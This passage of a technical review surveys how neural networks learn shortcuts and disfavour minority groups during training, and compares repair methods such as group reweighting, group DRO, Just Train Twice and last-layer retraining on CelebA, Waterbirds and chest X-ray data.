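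Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, came closer to measuring amplification. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned copies of it on 11 equally large versions of the data, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The copy fine-tuned on the 100% version corresponds to a model for that group alone, and the copy fine-tuned on the 50% version corresponds to a balanced joint model. Unlike Bell and Sagun's comparison, this one does not give the joint model more data than the single-group model.

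The results varied widely. In chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. In a collection of skin photographs, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. Some of the groups for which the initial model performed worst gained almost nothing from a larger share of the data, so Bell and Sagun's success with extra images on FairFace may not generalise.

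Alloula and colleagues attribute the differences to how far apart the groups lie in the pretrained model's internal representation. If the model represents patients with the same diagnosis similarly whatever their group, examples from one group are as useful as examples from the other. They proved a version of this for the case in which only the last layer changes during fine-tuning. In their experiments, groups that lay further apart were also more sensitive to their share of the data.

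When a group's accuracy does not depend on its share of the data, joint and separate training give it the same accuracy. If that holds for both groups and their accuracies differ, k is about 1. But all the models Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned had already been trained on a mixture of groups, so k could still differ from 1 in networks trained from scratch, such as those Bell and Sagun trained on FairFace.

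## How the favoured group changes during training

Most of the studies of balanced groups compared accuracy at the end of training. But a classifier can favour one group early in training and another later, so the size and even the direction of the accuracy gap between them can depend on when training stops.

### Two groups and a stream of examples

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, worked out the whole course of training for a simple classifier. They used the same kind of data as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, in which each group is a cloud of points with its own labelling rule. Here there are two groups, + and −, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. Each example is a list of d numbers, each labelling rule is a set of weights, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum. The other quantities are:

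- v, the squared distance from the origin to each centre
- Δ₊ and Δ₋, the variance of each group's inputs around its centre
- ρ, the share of examples that belong to group +
- T, the cosine of the angle between the two labelling rules, which is 1 if they are the same
- η, the step size

One linear classifier learns both groups by gradient descent on the squared error. It sees each example only once, so it cannot memorise them. Time t is the number of examples seen so far, divided by d. When d is large, random fluctuations average out and training follows a set of equations that Jain and colleagues solved exactly.

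Shortcuts are a special case of this model. Suppose the groups have the same size, the same variance Δ and the same labelling rule, but the rule leans slightly towards the line that joins the two centres. Most examples in group + then have the label +1, and most in group − have −1. Group membership becomes a shortcut, and the labelling rule is the core feature. The classifier learns them on two timescales:

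τ_short = 1/(η(v + Δ)) and τ_core = 1/(ηΔ)

Each is the time a weight takes to cover 63% of the distance to its final value. They differ because the average squared input is v + Δ along the line between the centres and Δ in every other direction. Gradient descent moves faster in directions where the inputs are larger, as it did with the factor of 3 in the two-parameter example.

In the case that Jain and colleagues plotted, η = 0.5, v = 16, Δ = 0.1, and the shortcut gives the right label for 90% of examples. The timescales are 1/(0.5 × 16.1) = 0.12 and 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20, so the classifier learns the shortcut about 160 times sooner. With 1,000 inputs, their solution gives the following progress, where the core weight is the part of the labelling rule at right angles to the shortcut:

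| Examples seen | Shortcut weight, share of final value | Core weight, share of final value |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 98% | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 100% | 95% |

The classifier's weights first point almost exactly along the shortcut, then turn until they are nearly parallel to the labelling rule. Jain and colleagues therefore call the shortcut's effect transient.

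The shortcut's weight never falls during training, although the core weight outgrows it. Putting the same values into the formulas shows that the fully trained classifier still gets about 86% of the conflicting examples wrong, and that its overall accuracy rises only from 90% to about 91%. This happens because the classifier is trained on squared error. In group +, 90% of the labels are +1 and 10% are −1, so the average label is 0.8 and training pulls the group's average score to about 0.8 as well. As a result, only examples far on the negative side of the boundary get a negative score.

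### Three phases

When the groups also differ in size and variance, the advantage can change hands twice. Jain and colleagues give an example with v = 100, η = 0.03 and T = 0.9:

| | Group + | Group − |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples | 75% | 25% |
| Variance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Examples labelled +1 | 67% | 56% |

Class imbalance determines which group the classifier favours in the first phase. The two groups' centres are far apart, so the classifier quickly learns to distinguish the groups. Because it has no constant term, it must give them opposite scores, even though +1 is the more common label in both. Group + gets the positive scores because it is larger and its labels are more lopsided. At this point the classifier answers +1 for nearly everyone in group + and −1 for nearly everyone in group −, which is right for 67% of group + and 44% of group −.

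In the second phase, variance matters most. The classifier begins to learn the labelling rules, and larger inputs produce larger gradients. If the groups' centres coincide and their rules are similar, the loss for group − initially falls about √(Δ₋/Δ₊) times as fast as the loss for group +, or 2.2 times as fast here. The loss for group − drops below the loss for group +.

Group size comes into play last. In the end, the classifier's weights lie closer to the rule of whichever group has the larger product of share and standard deviation. Group + therefore wins if

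ρ√Δ₊ > (1 − ρ)√Δ₋

In the example, the products are 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24 and 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.18, so the advantage returns to group +. With these variances, group + is favoured at the end only if it makes up more than 69% of the data, so equal shares would favour group −.

Jain and colleagues derived this rule for groups with the same centre, and it predicts which group has the lower loss only if the steps are small. Large steps add an error that grows with a group's variance, which can put the more varied group at a disadvantage.

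A more serious limitation is that the paper defines the favoured group by its squared error. If the centres coincide, the weights start at zero and the steps are small, the weights keep the same direction throughout training and only grow longer. Their length affects the squared error, but a linear classifier's yes-or-no answers depend only on their direction. In another of the paper's examples, group + makes up 80% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while group − has a variance of 1. The loss is at first lower for group − and later lower for group +. With small steps, however, the paper's formulas give an accuracy of 93.7% for group + and 92.0% for group − from the first step to the last. The losses can therefore cross without changing which group gets more wrong answers.

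### Tests on networks and images

Experiments with real networks are needed to show that the two groups' accuracies can cross too. Jain and colleagues first trained two-layer networks on artificial data with the logistic loss, and both the losses and the error rates of the two groups crossed twice. The same happened in networks with up to five layers and with hidden layers of 2 to 1,024 units. With strong weight decay, the group with the higher variance was instead favoured at the end of training, because small weights suit large inputs.

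The next experiment used handwritten digits (MNIST), with 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. A two-layer network had to detect whether a digit had been rotated, and the rotation angle differed between the groups. Multiplying a group's pixel values by a constant changed its variance. In one test, group + supplied only 10% of the images but had five times the standard deviation of group −. The rule for the final preference multiplies each group's share of the images by its relative standard deviation, which gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for group + and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for group −. The network should therefore favour group + early in training and group − late, and the average over 100 runs matched this prediction. When the groups also had different shares of rotated digits, an extra phase appeared at the start.

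In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Jain and colleagues put four classes in each group and used the average brightness of the images as a stand-in for variance. The darker group needed more images to end with the same loss as the brighter one. Changing each group's share of the images barely affected the loss curves until near the end of training, when the curves separated. Both results agree with the theory, though classes that differ in brightness also differ in many other ways.

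The CelebA test is closer to ordinary practice. Jain and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer, with the logistic loss. One attribute was the label and another defined the groups. The group with higher accuracy switched during training for three of the plotted pairs: eyeglasses with bags under the eyes, bangs with blurriness, and youth with blond hair. The accuracy gaps were only a few percentage points, and several other pairs showed no reversal. Jain and colleagues chose the plotted pairs because they showed reversals and did not report how many pairs showed none, so the test shows that reversals happen on face data but not how common they are.

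*Benchmarking Fairness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) found larger differences in timing in networks whose units communicate in pulses. On a set of face photographs, one network's accuracy at the first measurement was above 80% for African faces but 4.5% for Indian faces, and the latter took several epochs (passes through the training data) to recover. The study attributes this partly to the design of the networks. It did not vary the groups' size, variance or mix of labels, so its results do not show which of these caused the delay.

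### Why the minority comes last

A linear classifier cannot follow two different rules at once, so one group has to lose. A large network has room for both. Bachoc and colleagues examined how long such a network takes to get round to the smaller group. They split the loss into two parts,

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L₁ is the sum of the losses on majority examples divided by the total number of examples, and L₀ is the same for the minority. For a small minority, L₀ and its gradient are usually small.

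Now take a model that minimises L₁ alone, as if the minority did not exist. Bachoc and colleagues call it a "stereotypical" predictor. The majority's gradient is zero there, so the only force left is the weak pull of the minority. Any move away from this point raises L₁, and the more sharply L₁ curves upwards, the sooner that rise cancels the minority's pull. The best model for everyone must therefore lie nearby. Their theorem says that if the gradient and curvature of L₀ never exceed τ, and the curvature of L₁ near its own solutions is at least δ, then each solution for the majority has a partner for the full data within a distance of

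4τ/δ

provided τ is small enough compared with δ.

In an example with a single parameter x, the majority contributes L₁ = x²/2 to the full loss and the minority contributes L₀ = 0.03·(x − 1)²/2. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0 and the minority's at x = 1. The full loss is lowest at x = 0.03/1.03 ≈ 0.029, only about 3% of the way from the majority's optimum to the minority's.

The theorem's weakness is its dependence on δ. Large networks tend to have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Bachoc and colleagues note that a small penalty on the weights gives the loss some curvature in every direction, but δ may then be so small that the bound allows a large distance.

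The same geometry accounts for the order of learning. Bachoc and colleagues proved that, except within a distance of 2τ/δ of points where the majority's gradient vanishes, a small enough gradient step on the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. Most of the journey therefore improves the model for the majority, and the minority may gain little until the end. By then the gradient is small and each step is short. Shrinking the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its length takes a time of at least

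(1/Λ)·log(1/ε)

where Λ is the largest curvature of the full loss. In the one-parameter example, with a step size of 0.01, closing 99% of the last gap takes about 445 steps, although the gap is only 0.029 wide.

This bound applies to a path that runs exactly through the majority's solution, which Bachoc and colleagues call "unlucky". The bound does not depend on the size of the minority, so it cannot by itself explain why smaller minorities took longer in their experiments.

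### How much extra training the minority needs

To measure the last stage of training, Bachoc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cars from trucks after removing most of the cars, so that cars made up about 3% of the images. They first trained on the majority alone. Because the minority here was a class, this meant training only on trucks, and the network could minimise its loss by answering "truck" every time. They then continued training on all the data. Over 30 runs, this second stage took 469 epochs on average, and it produced a working classifier while changing the weights by only 0.6% of their total length.

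The 469 epochs are also close to a worst case, because networks rarely start from a solution for the majority alone. In a related comparison, a network that started from such a solution took 600 epochs to classify 99% of the cars in the training set correctly, while one that started from random weights took 140. Training only until overall accuracy reached 99% took 100 epochs, but the loss on cars was much higher. Because cars made up 3% of the data, a network can reach 99% overall accuracy while misclassifying a third of them.

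Other tests began from ordinary starting weights. Bachoc and colleagues recorded when overall training accuracy reached 90%, and how much longer the minority took to reach the same level:

| Data and network | Minority | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class cut to 1% of its images | 292% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class cut to 30% | 113% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class cut to 80% | 0% |
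| Satellite images, ResNet-18 | Bluish images, 3% of the data | 45% |
| US census records, TabNet | High-income women, 3% of the data | 416% |

The two 3% minorities differ by a factor of nine, so a minority's size is clearly not all that matters. Larger networks generally needed less extra training. With one CIFAR-10 class cut to 1%, the smallest network, with about half a million parameters, needed 450% extra training, while the largest, with 42 million, needed 145%. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, did not remove the delay, which was 465% for ResNet-18.

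All of these figures describe accuracy on the training set, where a model can also improve by memorising. On CIFAR-10, the minority's test accuracy did rise late in training as well. The census records are less encouraging. Bachoc and colleagues also fitted them with XGBoost, which builds a long series of decision trees instead of a neural network:

| Training time | High-income women, training | High-income women, test | Everyone, test |
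|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 86.8% |
| 82.9 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 85.8% |

After the first 8 seconds of training, the model kept getting better at classifying the women in the training set, but not women it hadn't seen. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would wrongly conclude that longer training had fixed the problem.

### When a shortcut fades and when it persists

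In the model of Jain and colleagues, every conflicting example is new, so only the core feature can reduce the error on it. On a fixed dataset, memorisation can also reduce this error, and the max-margin result explains why training tends to favour memorisation. The effect appears to persist on CelebA, where *FairDropout* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50's worst-group test accuracy levelled off at around 45% under standard training. In a network trained so that particular neurons did the memorising, switching those neurons off raised the figure to around 80%.

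The speed at which the weights converge also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the distance to the final weights shrinks as exp(−t/τ), while with logistic loss, progress slows as the gradient fades. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the core feature is always right and a linear rule can use it. Even when unlimited training would lead to a solution that ignores the shortcut, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's can shrink as slowly as 1/log t.

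The logarithm comes from the logistic loss, which is almost exp(−margin) for large margins. Suppose the core feature equals the label and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time. The shortcut's contribution to the score then settles at ½·log 9 ≈ 1.1, where the gradients from ordinary and conflicting examples cancel. The core feature's contribution keeps growing with training time t, but only as log(0.6t). It is about 6.4 at t = 1,000 and 13.3 at t = 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only roughly doubles it.

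Early in training, the classifier already gets conflicting examples right when the core feature is clear, but it misclassifies those in which the feature is faint, such as a blond man photographed in poor light. At t = 1,000, the shortcut outweighs any core signal weaker than 17% of the normal strength, and by t = 1,000,000 it outweighs only those weaker than 8%.

A shortcut can last even when the training data are unlimited. LaBonte and Muthukumar also trained on a stream of fresh examples, but the shortcut never completely disappeared from their nonlinear network, which was trained with the logistic loss. The shortcut therefore fades so neatly in the solution of Jain and colleagues partly because they use the squared error and a linear classifier.

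### What this means for early stopping

Both theories suggest that short training is risky. If training stops early, the classifier may still rely on the shortcut, or may not yet have learned much about the minority. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, but warn that larger networks can also rely more on shortcuts.

But on a fixed dataset, longer training also gives a network more time to memorise its training examples. Puli and colleagues got their best standard CelebA model by stopping training early. Bell and Sagun's ResNet-18, however, amplified the gap between balanced groups most when it was early in training.

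A language model can start to favour one gender late in training. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9b, an open research model from 2023. Each prompt asked for the gender of a person in a sentence, such as a worker whose gender was clear from a pronoun. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became more accurate and more confident when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". Stopping training at that point would have cut the difference between the two from 0.73 to 0.05, on a measure of how far the model's probabilities were from the right answer. It would also have reduced accuracy by 1.7% on a general test of word prediction.

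That trade-off may be worse than it looks. A model that is equally unsure about men and women also has a small difference on this measure, and Pythia was less confident earlier in training. The five repetitions used the same training run and changed only the order of the answer options. Patel and colleagues add that stopping early works around the bias instead of removing it, and could worsen a bias that they did not measure.

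Even when groups do best at different times, stopping training at the same point for all of them can raise error only slightly. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) sorted examples into sets by how uncertain their target values were and chose the best epoch separately for each set. This lowered the median test error by 0.18% with five sets and 0.11% with ten. However, the sets were not demographic groups, and a small change in the median does not rule out a large loss for one set.

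These studies do not support a general rule about stopping training early or late, so a developer has to measure each group's accuracy on held-out data throughout training. Repair methods that use a model's early mistakes to identify conflicting examples call for the same caution because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the model's bias at that stage may differ from the bias it would have when finished.

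### Auditing more than one checkpoint

Fairness research has mostly measured bias after training has ended, as *Position* (2026) observes, so an audit typically examines a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment in training. The audit's result may not hold for a version trained for longer, either because of slow changes of the kind Jain and colleagues describe or because of random variation.

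Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict income from US census data and compared error rates for women and men. The gap swung widely from one epoch to the next, even after overall performance had settled. They then trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same order of examples, and 50 with the same starting weights but different orders. The gaps rose and fell together across runs that shared an order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 across runs with different orders. When the task was recognising smiles in CelebA photos, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.01. The most recent batches of examples largely determined which group had the advantage.

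Predictions were least stable for small groups. High-income women were the rarest combination of label and gender in the census data, and the share of them whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice that of any other combination. Audits are therefore least reliable for small groups, which are their most likely subjects.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. An auditor can therefore estimate the random variation from a single run if the developer has kept the checkpoints. Their networks had only one hidden layer of 64 units, so the match may not be as close for a large model. Checkpoints from the end of a run would also miss a slow reversal, which shows up only in checkpoints spread across training.

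Ganesh and colleagues gave fully trained networks one more epoch on the same examples, ordered so that the last batches had a chosen mix of labels for women. Depending on the mix, the gap shrank or widened, while overall performance changed little. A company could exploit this effect by adding such an epoch just before an audit to make a model look fairer, then resume normal training afterward.

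## What repairs to data and to training achieve

If a shortcut causes a group's errors, changing what sustains the shortcut should reduce those errors. Each repair method therefore also tests whether the shortcut is the cause. The test is most informative when the repair changes only one thing, but few do. For example, balancing CelebA by discarding images also changes how common blond hair is.

### Balancing the groups

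Idrissi and colleagues compared two ways of balancing the groups in CelebA and Waterbirds, and also tried balancing only the labels. Subsampling discards examples until every combination of label and group has as many examples as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws the rare combinations more often. Every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and was tried with 50 random hyperparameter settings.

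On CelebA, reweighting by label alone raised worst-group accuracy from 79.7% to 82.9%, and reweighting by label and gender raised it to 84.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the rarer blond-haired examples more weight, which does not remove the link between hair color and gender. The differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so this breakdown of the gain is only a rough estimate.

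Subsampling by label and gender did slightly better, at 85.6%, with 5,548 of the 162,770 images. On Waterbirds, subsampling used 224 of 4,795 images and reached 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for standard training. A network can hardly learn to recognise birds from 224 images, so most of its useful features presumably came from pretraining on ImageNet.

Reweighting works only if something stops the network from fitting every training example. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell 12 points with reweighting by group but 1.5 points with subsampling. This is consistent with the max-margin theory, in which removing examples can change the final solution but reweighting them cannot.

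### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective and keeps all the data. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in group g

Here θ is the network's parameters and n_g is the size of group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it multiplies the weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them in the next gradient step. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight. Reweighting by frequency can't do this, because its weights depend only on how rare each group is.

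Sagawa and colleagues trained on the same CelebA images with both objectives and with two strengths of weight decay. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

| | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1,000 times stronger | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Neither strong weight decay nor training on the worst-group loss helped by itself. With the usual weight decay, networks trained on either the average loss or the worst-group loss fitted the training images almost perfectly, so every group had little loss left to reduce. With strong weight decay, the network could not fit every image, and the choice of loss determined which ones it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy on the training images was then 40.4% with the average loss and 93.4% with the worst-group loss.

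The experiment shows that a network can learn from these images without failing on blond men. However, group DRO uses the group label of every training example, which standard training does not.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* avoids labelling the groups in the training set. In the first stage, a standard network trains for a limited number of epochs, and the method collects the set E of training examples that this network misclassifies. Training has to stop early, because a network that fits all its training data leaves E empty. In the second stage, a new network trains on all the data, with each example in E counted λ times:

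λ·Σ ℓ (over examples in E) + Σ ℓ (over all other examples)

On CelebA, E contained 94.7% of the blond men, but only 9.4% of the examples in E were blond men. The paper's figures for each group imply that about three quarters of E were blond women, so on this task the method works largely by giving more weight to the rare label, blond.

Two experiments on Waterbirds support this reading. Removing the waterbirds on water from E lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though those pictures fit the shortcut. Replacing every example in E with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86%, so the mix of groups in E matters much more than which examples represent each group.

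Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose its settings. Choosing them by average accuracy instead reduced worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. A small number of labels is enough, since using 993 validation images gave 82.2%. But in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA averaged 75.6%, below the 79.7% of carefully tuned standard training.

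### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods change the whole network, so they cannot show which part is at fault. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) changed only the last layer, which computes weighted sums of the network's internal features. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, froze every layer except the last, and fitted a new last layer to held-out images with equal numbers from each group.

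Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. Since the internal features did not change, the standard network must already have contained most of the information needed, but its last layer had given that information too little weight.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, without changing the network, it scored 94%, almost as high as a network trained on balanced data.

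In the same experiment, a network trained only on birds against grey could not learn the background shortcut from those pictures, yet it scored just 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy about as much as misleading ones, which is a reason to interpret worst-group accuracy with caution.

ImageNet contains many birds, so pretraining could have supplied the core features here too. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles from Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label correctly in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new classifier trained on the frozen features recognised the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. It did less well when the digit always predicted the label correctly. So a perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning a difficult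 core feature properly, which is consistent with gradient starvation.

Refitting only the last layer also cannot always undo a network's reliance on a particular feature. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

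Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, did the reverse and fitted only the last layer to the skewed data. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia in patients for whom age and pneumonia were unrelated, then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer to diagnose heart failure. In their most extreme training data, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. On 111 test patients for whom age and heart failure were unrelated, their method achieved an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for standard training.

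The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.73 to 0.92 and 0.54 to 0.77), but the improvement also appeared for shortcuts based on sex and body-mass index. Kirichenko and colleagues combined features learned from skewed data with a last layer trained on balanced data, while Jabbour and colleagues combined features learned from unskewed data with a last layer trained on skewed data. Both combinations reduced reliance on the shortcut. This suggests that a model relies strongly on a shortcut only when its features make the shortcut easy to detect and its last layer gives those features weight.

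The method of Jabbour and colleagues depends on a related task without the same skew. They tested this by blurring the images to different degrees, making the amount of blur an artificial shortcut. Most of the benefit disappeared when blur was also strongly linked to pneumonia and was easy enough to detect.

### The scores side by side

The table gives worst-group accuracy before each slash and average accuracy after it. A dash means that the study did not report the figure.

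| Method and year of the score | Group labels needed | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (2022) | None | 46.9% / 95.3% | 74.9% / 98.1% |
| Standard training, tuned for the worst group (2021) | Validation | 79.7% / – | 85.5% / – |
| Reweighting by group (2019) | Training and validation | 83.3% / 92.9% | 88.0% / 95.1% |
| Subsampling by group (2021) | Training and validation | 85.6% / – | 89.1% / – |
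| Group DRO (2019) | Training and validation | 88.9% / 92.9% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| Just Train Twice (2021) | Validation | 81.1% / 88.0% | 86.7% / 93.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (2022) | Validation, also used for training | 88.3% / 91.3% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| Memorisation-guided selection (2026) | None | – | 91.9% / 92.8% |

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice among the best methods. On CelebA, group DRO scores 42 points above ordinary training but only about 9 points above the tuned version of standard training. Much of a repair's apparent benefit can therefore come from checking accuracy by group when choosing settings. With such checks, the margin-control losses reach 79% to 83% on CelebA, only slightly above the tuned baseline.

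Newer CelebA results are harder to compare because the methods differ more. *FairDropout* (2025) reached about 80%. The best vision-language model in the 2026 tests by Sarridis and colleagues reached 89.2%, about the same as group DRO in 2019.

### Selecting examples by how the network learns them

The 2026 method in the table comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. It begins with a condition for when the shortcut wins early in training:

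β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of training examples that fit the shortcut. Those examples push the network towards the shortcut and the remaining 1 − α push it away, so the net push is 2α − 1. The two-parameter example of gradient descent meets the condition if strength means the square of a feature's size, since 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 > 1.

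Fazla and Hashemi proved that in very wide networks, when the condition holds, the expected margin is positive for every ordinary example and negative for every conflicting one for a period at the start of training. During that period, an example's loss mostly indicates whether it fits the shortcut and is a poor guide to how difficult its core feature is.

The theorem does not give the length of the period, and nobody can check its condition before training on real images because the paper does not define the two strengths. The theorem also suits some datasets better than others. Only 55% of CelebA images fit the rule "women are blond and men are not", so 2α − 1 is about 0.1 and gender would have to be almost ten times as strong as hair colour to meet the condition. A single α is also a poor description of the shortcut of answering "not blond" for men, because that shortcut has no counterpart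 for women.

The method uses two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty:

1. Train a first network, and after each epoch give more weight to the examples with a low loss. This exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Freeze it, then train a second network with the logarithm of the first one's probabilities added to its scores. The first network already supplies the shortcut, so the second gains more from learning the core feature.
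3. Average each example's loss over the course of training, separately for each network. These averages stand in for how strongly a network has to memorise the example.
4. Keep the examples that were hard for the first network, which should be mostly conflicting ones. Fill the remaining places with examples that were easy for it, using the second network's losses to choose among them.
5. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples.

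With 10% of the Waterbirds data, this network reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for a network trained on all the data with balanced labels. A random selection of the same size gave 62.2%, and one balanced with the true group labels gave 92.7%, so the gain came from which examples the method chose. Waterbirds has only 240 conflicting pictures, and a 10% selection contains about 480 pictures. If the method finds most of the 240, it comes close to balancing the groups without using their labels.

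Fazla and Hashemi also found gains on three other image datasets. On one, a set of coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, the score rose from 56.6% to 83.4%. None of these tests involved demographic groups.

### Changing the images or correcting the scores

Another approach is to make the demographic cue harder to see. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, trained networks on chest X-rays that they had randomly rotated, sheared, shrunk and distorted as if through a fisheye lens. This needs no group labels. Averaged over ten findings, the gap in error rates between groups changed as follows:

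| Groups | Original images | Distorted images | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 points | 5.2 points | −5% |
| Age | 20.8 points | 17.9 points | −14% |
| Sex | 2.7 points | 2.1 points | −22% |

All the reductions are small compared with their uncertainty, and they fit the proposed explanation poorly. Distortion made race and age considerably harder for a network to detect, but the AUROC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. If hiding the demographic cue had closed the gaps, sex should have improved least, but it showed the largest relative improvement. The networks may have become fairer for another reason, such as less overfitting, or the differences may be due to chance.

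Kina and Petersen left both the images and the network alone and corrected only the final scores. Their shortcut was a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. A network that learns this link starts from a higher estimate of disease for anyone with a drain. The remedy, prevalence calibration, adjusts both groups to the same assumed disease rate π*:

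new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π*/(1 − π*)) − log(π_g/(1 − π_g))

where π_g is the disease rate of group g in the training data. If 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without are sick, and π* is 50%, the correction subtracts 1.1 from the log-odds of the first group and adds 1.1 to those of the second. In practice, Kina and Petersen estimated a separate correction for each group from validation data.

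The correction raised a standard network's AUROC on conflicting cases from 0.23 to 0.73, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases that fitted the shortcut. The network itself had not changed, so it must already have detected some real signs of disease, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds and hair. One frozen foundation model was overcorrected and became better on conflicting cases (0.87) than on the rest (0.76).

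The evidence is thin, because each test set had only 100 images, or 25 for each combination of disease and drain. An AUROC of 0.73 from so few images has a standard error of about 0.07. The ten repeated training runs do not reduce this error, because they all used the same test images. A drain is also not a demographic attribute. To apply the method to race or sex, a hospital would need to know each patient's group and correct each group's scores differently.

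### Deciding which feature is the shortcut

*Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) proposed a way to find shortcuts without group labels. The method fits a linear model to the data and removes every feature whose weight is more than twice the average size. On US census data, it removed capital gains from the features used to predict income. Changing a person's marital status to "husband" then altered 7.66% of a neural network's predictions, down from 21.18%.

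This is weak evidence of greater fairness. The study does not report accuracy or error rates for women and men, and it compares the method with Just Train Twice only on the amount of computation required. Adding false capital gains no longer changed any predictions, but this was certain once the network could not use capital gains. More fundamentally, a large weight doesn't make a feature a shortcut. Capital gains are part of many people's income, so they could just as well count as a core feature.

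The training data alone may not identify the shortcut, as with the drawings of stars and moons, so every repair method relies on group labels, someone's knowledge of the task, or an assumption to identify it. Just Train Twice and the memorisation-guided method both assume that the network learns the shortcut first. If the core feature is easier to learn, the network's early mistakes will instead be on examples where that feature is unclear or the label is wrong, and giving those examples more weight could do harm.

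Even methods that train without group labels usually depend on them for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Group labels help only with the shortcuts they describe. Suppose the label, a core feature and two shortcuts are all coded as +1 or −1, and each of the three features matches the label in 90% of examples, with independent errors. A linear model trained on squared error gives each feature a weight of 0.35. If a repair removes one shortcut, the weights on the other two features rise to 0.49, so the model relies more on the core feature but also more on the remaining shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 and called it a "whac-a-mole dilemma"; Fazla and Hashemi used a dataset from that study. In a face classifier, removing gender as a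 cue could similarly increase reliance on make-up or hair length.

### Who loses when the gap closes

A repair can also narrow a gap by lowering accuracy for the better-off groups. On CelebA, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. In a population with the same proportions as the training set, that means 7,600 more mistakes per 100,000 people, only about 850 of whom are blond men. The published figures imply that accuracy on people without blond hair fell from 97% to somewhere between 86% and 89%.

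Other methods reduce accuracy less. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2 points in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, and last-layer retraining lowered it by 4. Sagawa and colleagues also added a term to the objective that gave small groups priority. On Waterbirds, a moderate term brought the groups' accuracies close together, but a larger one raised accuracy on the small groups and lowered it on the large ones. Collecting more images of the harder group, as Bell and Sagun did with FairFace, at least takes no training data away from other groups.

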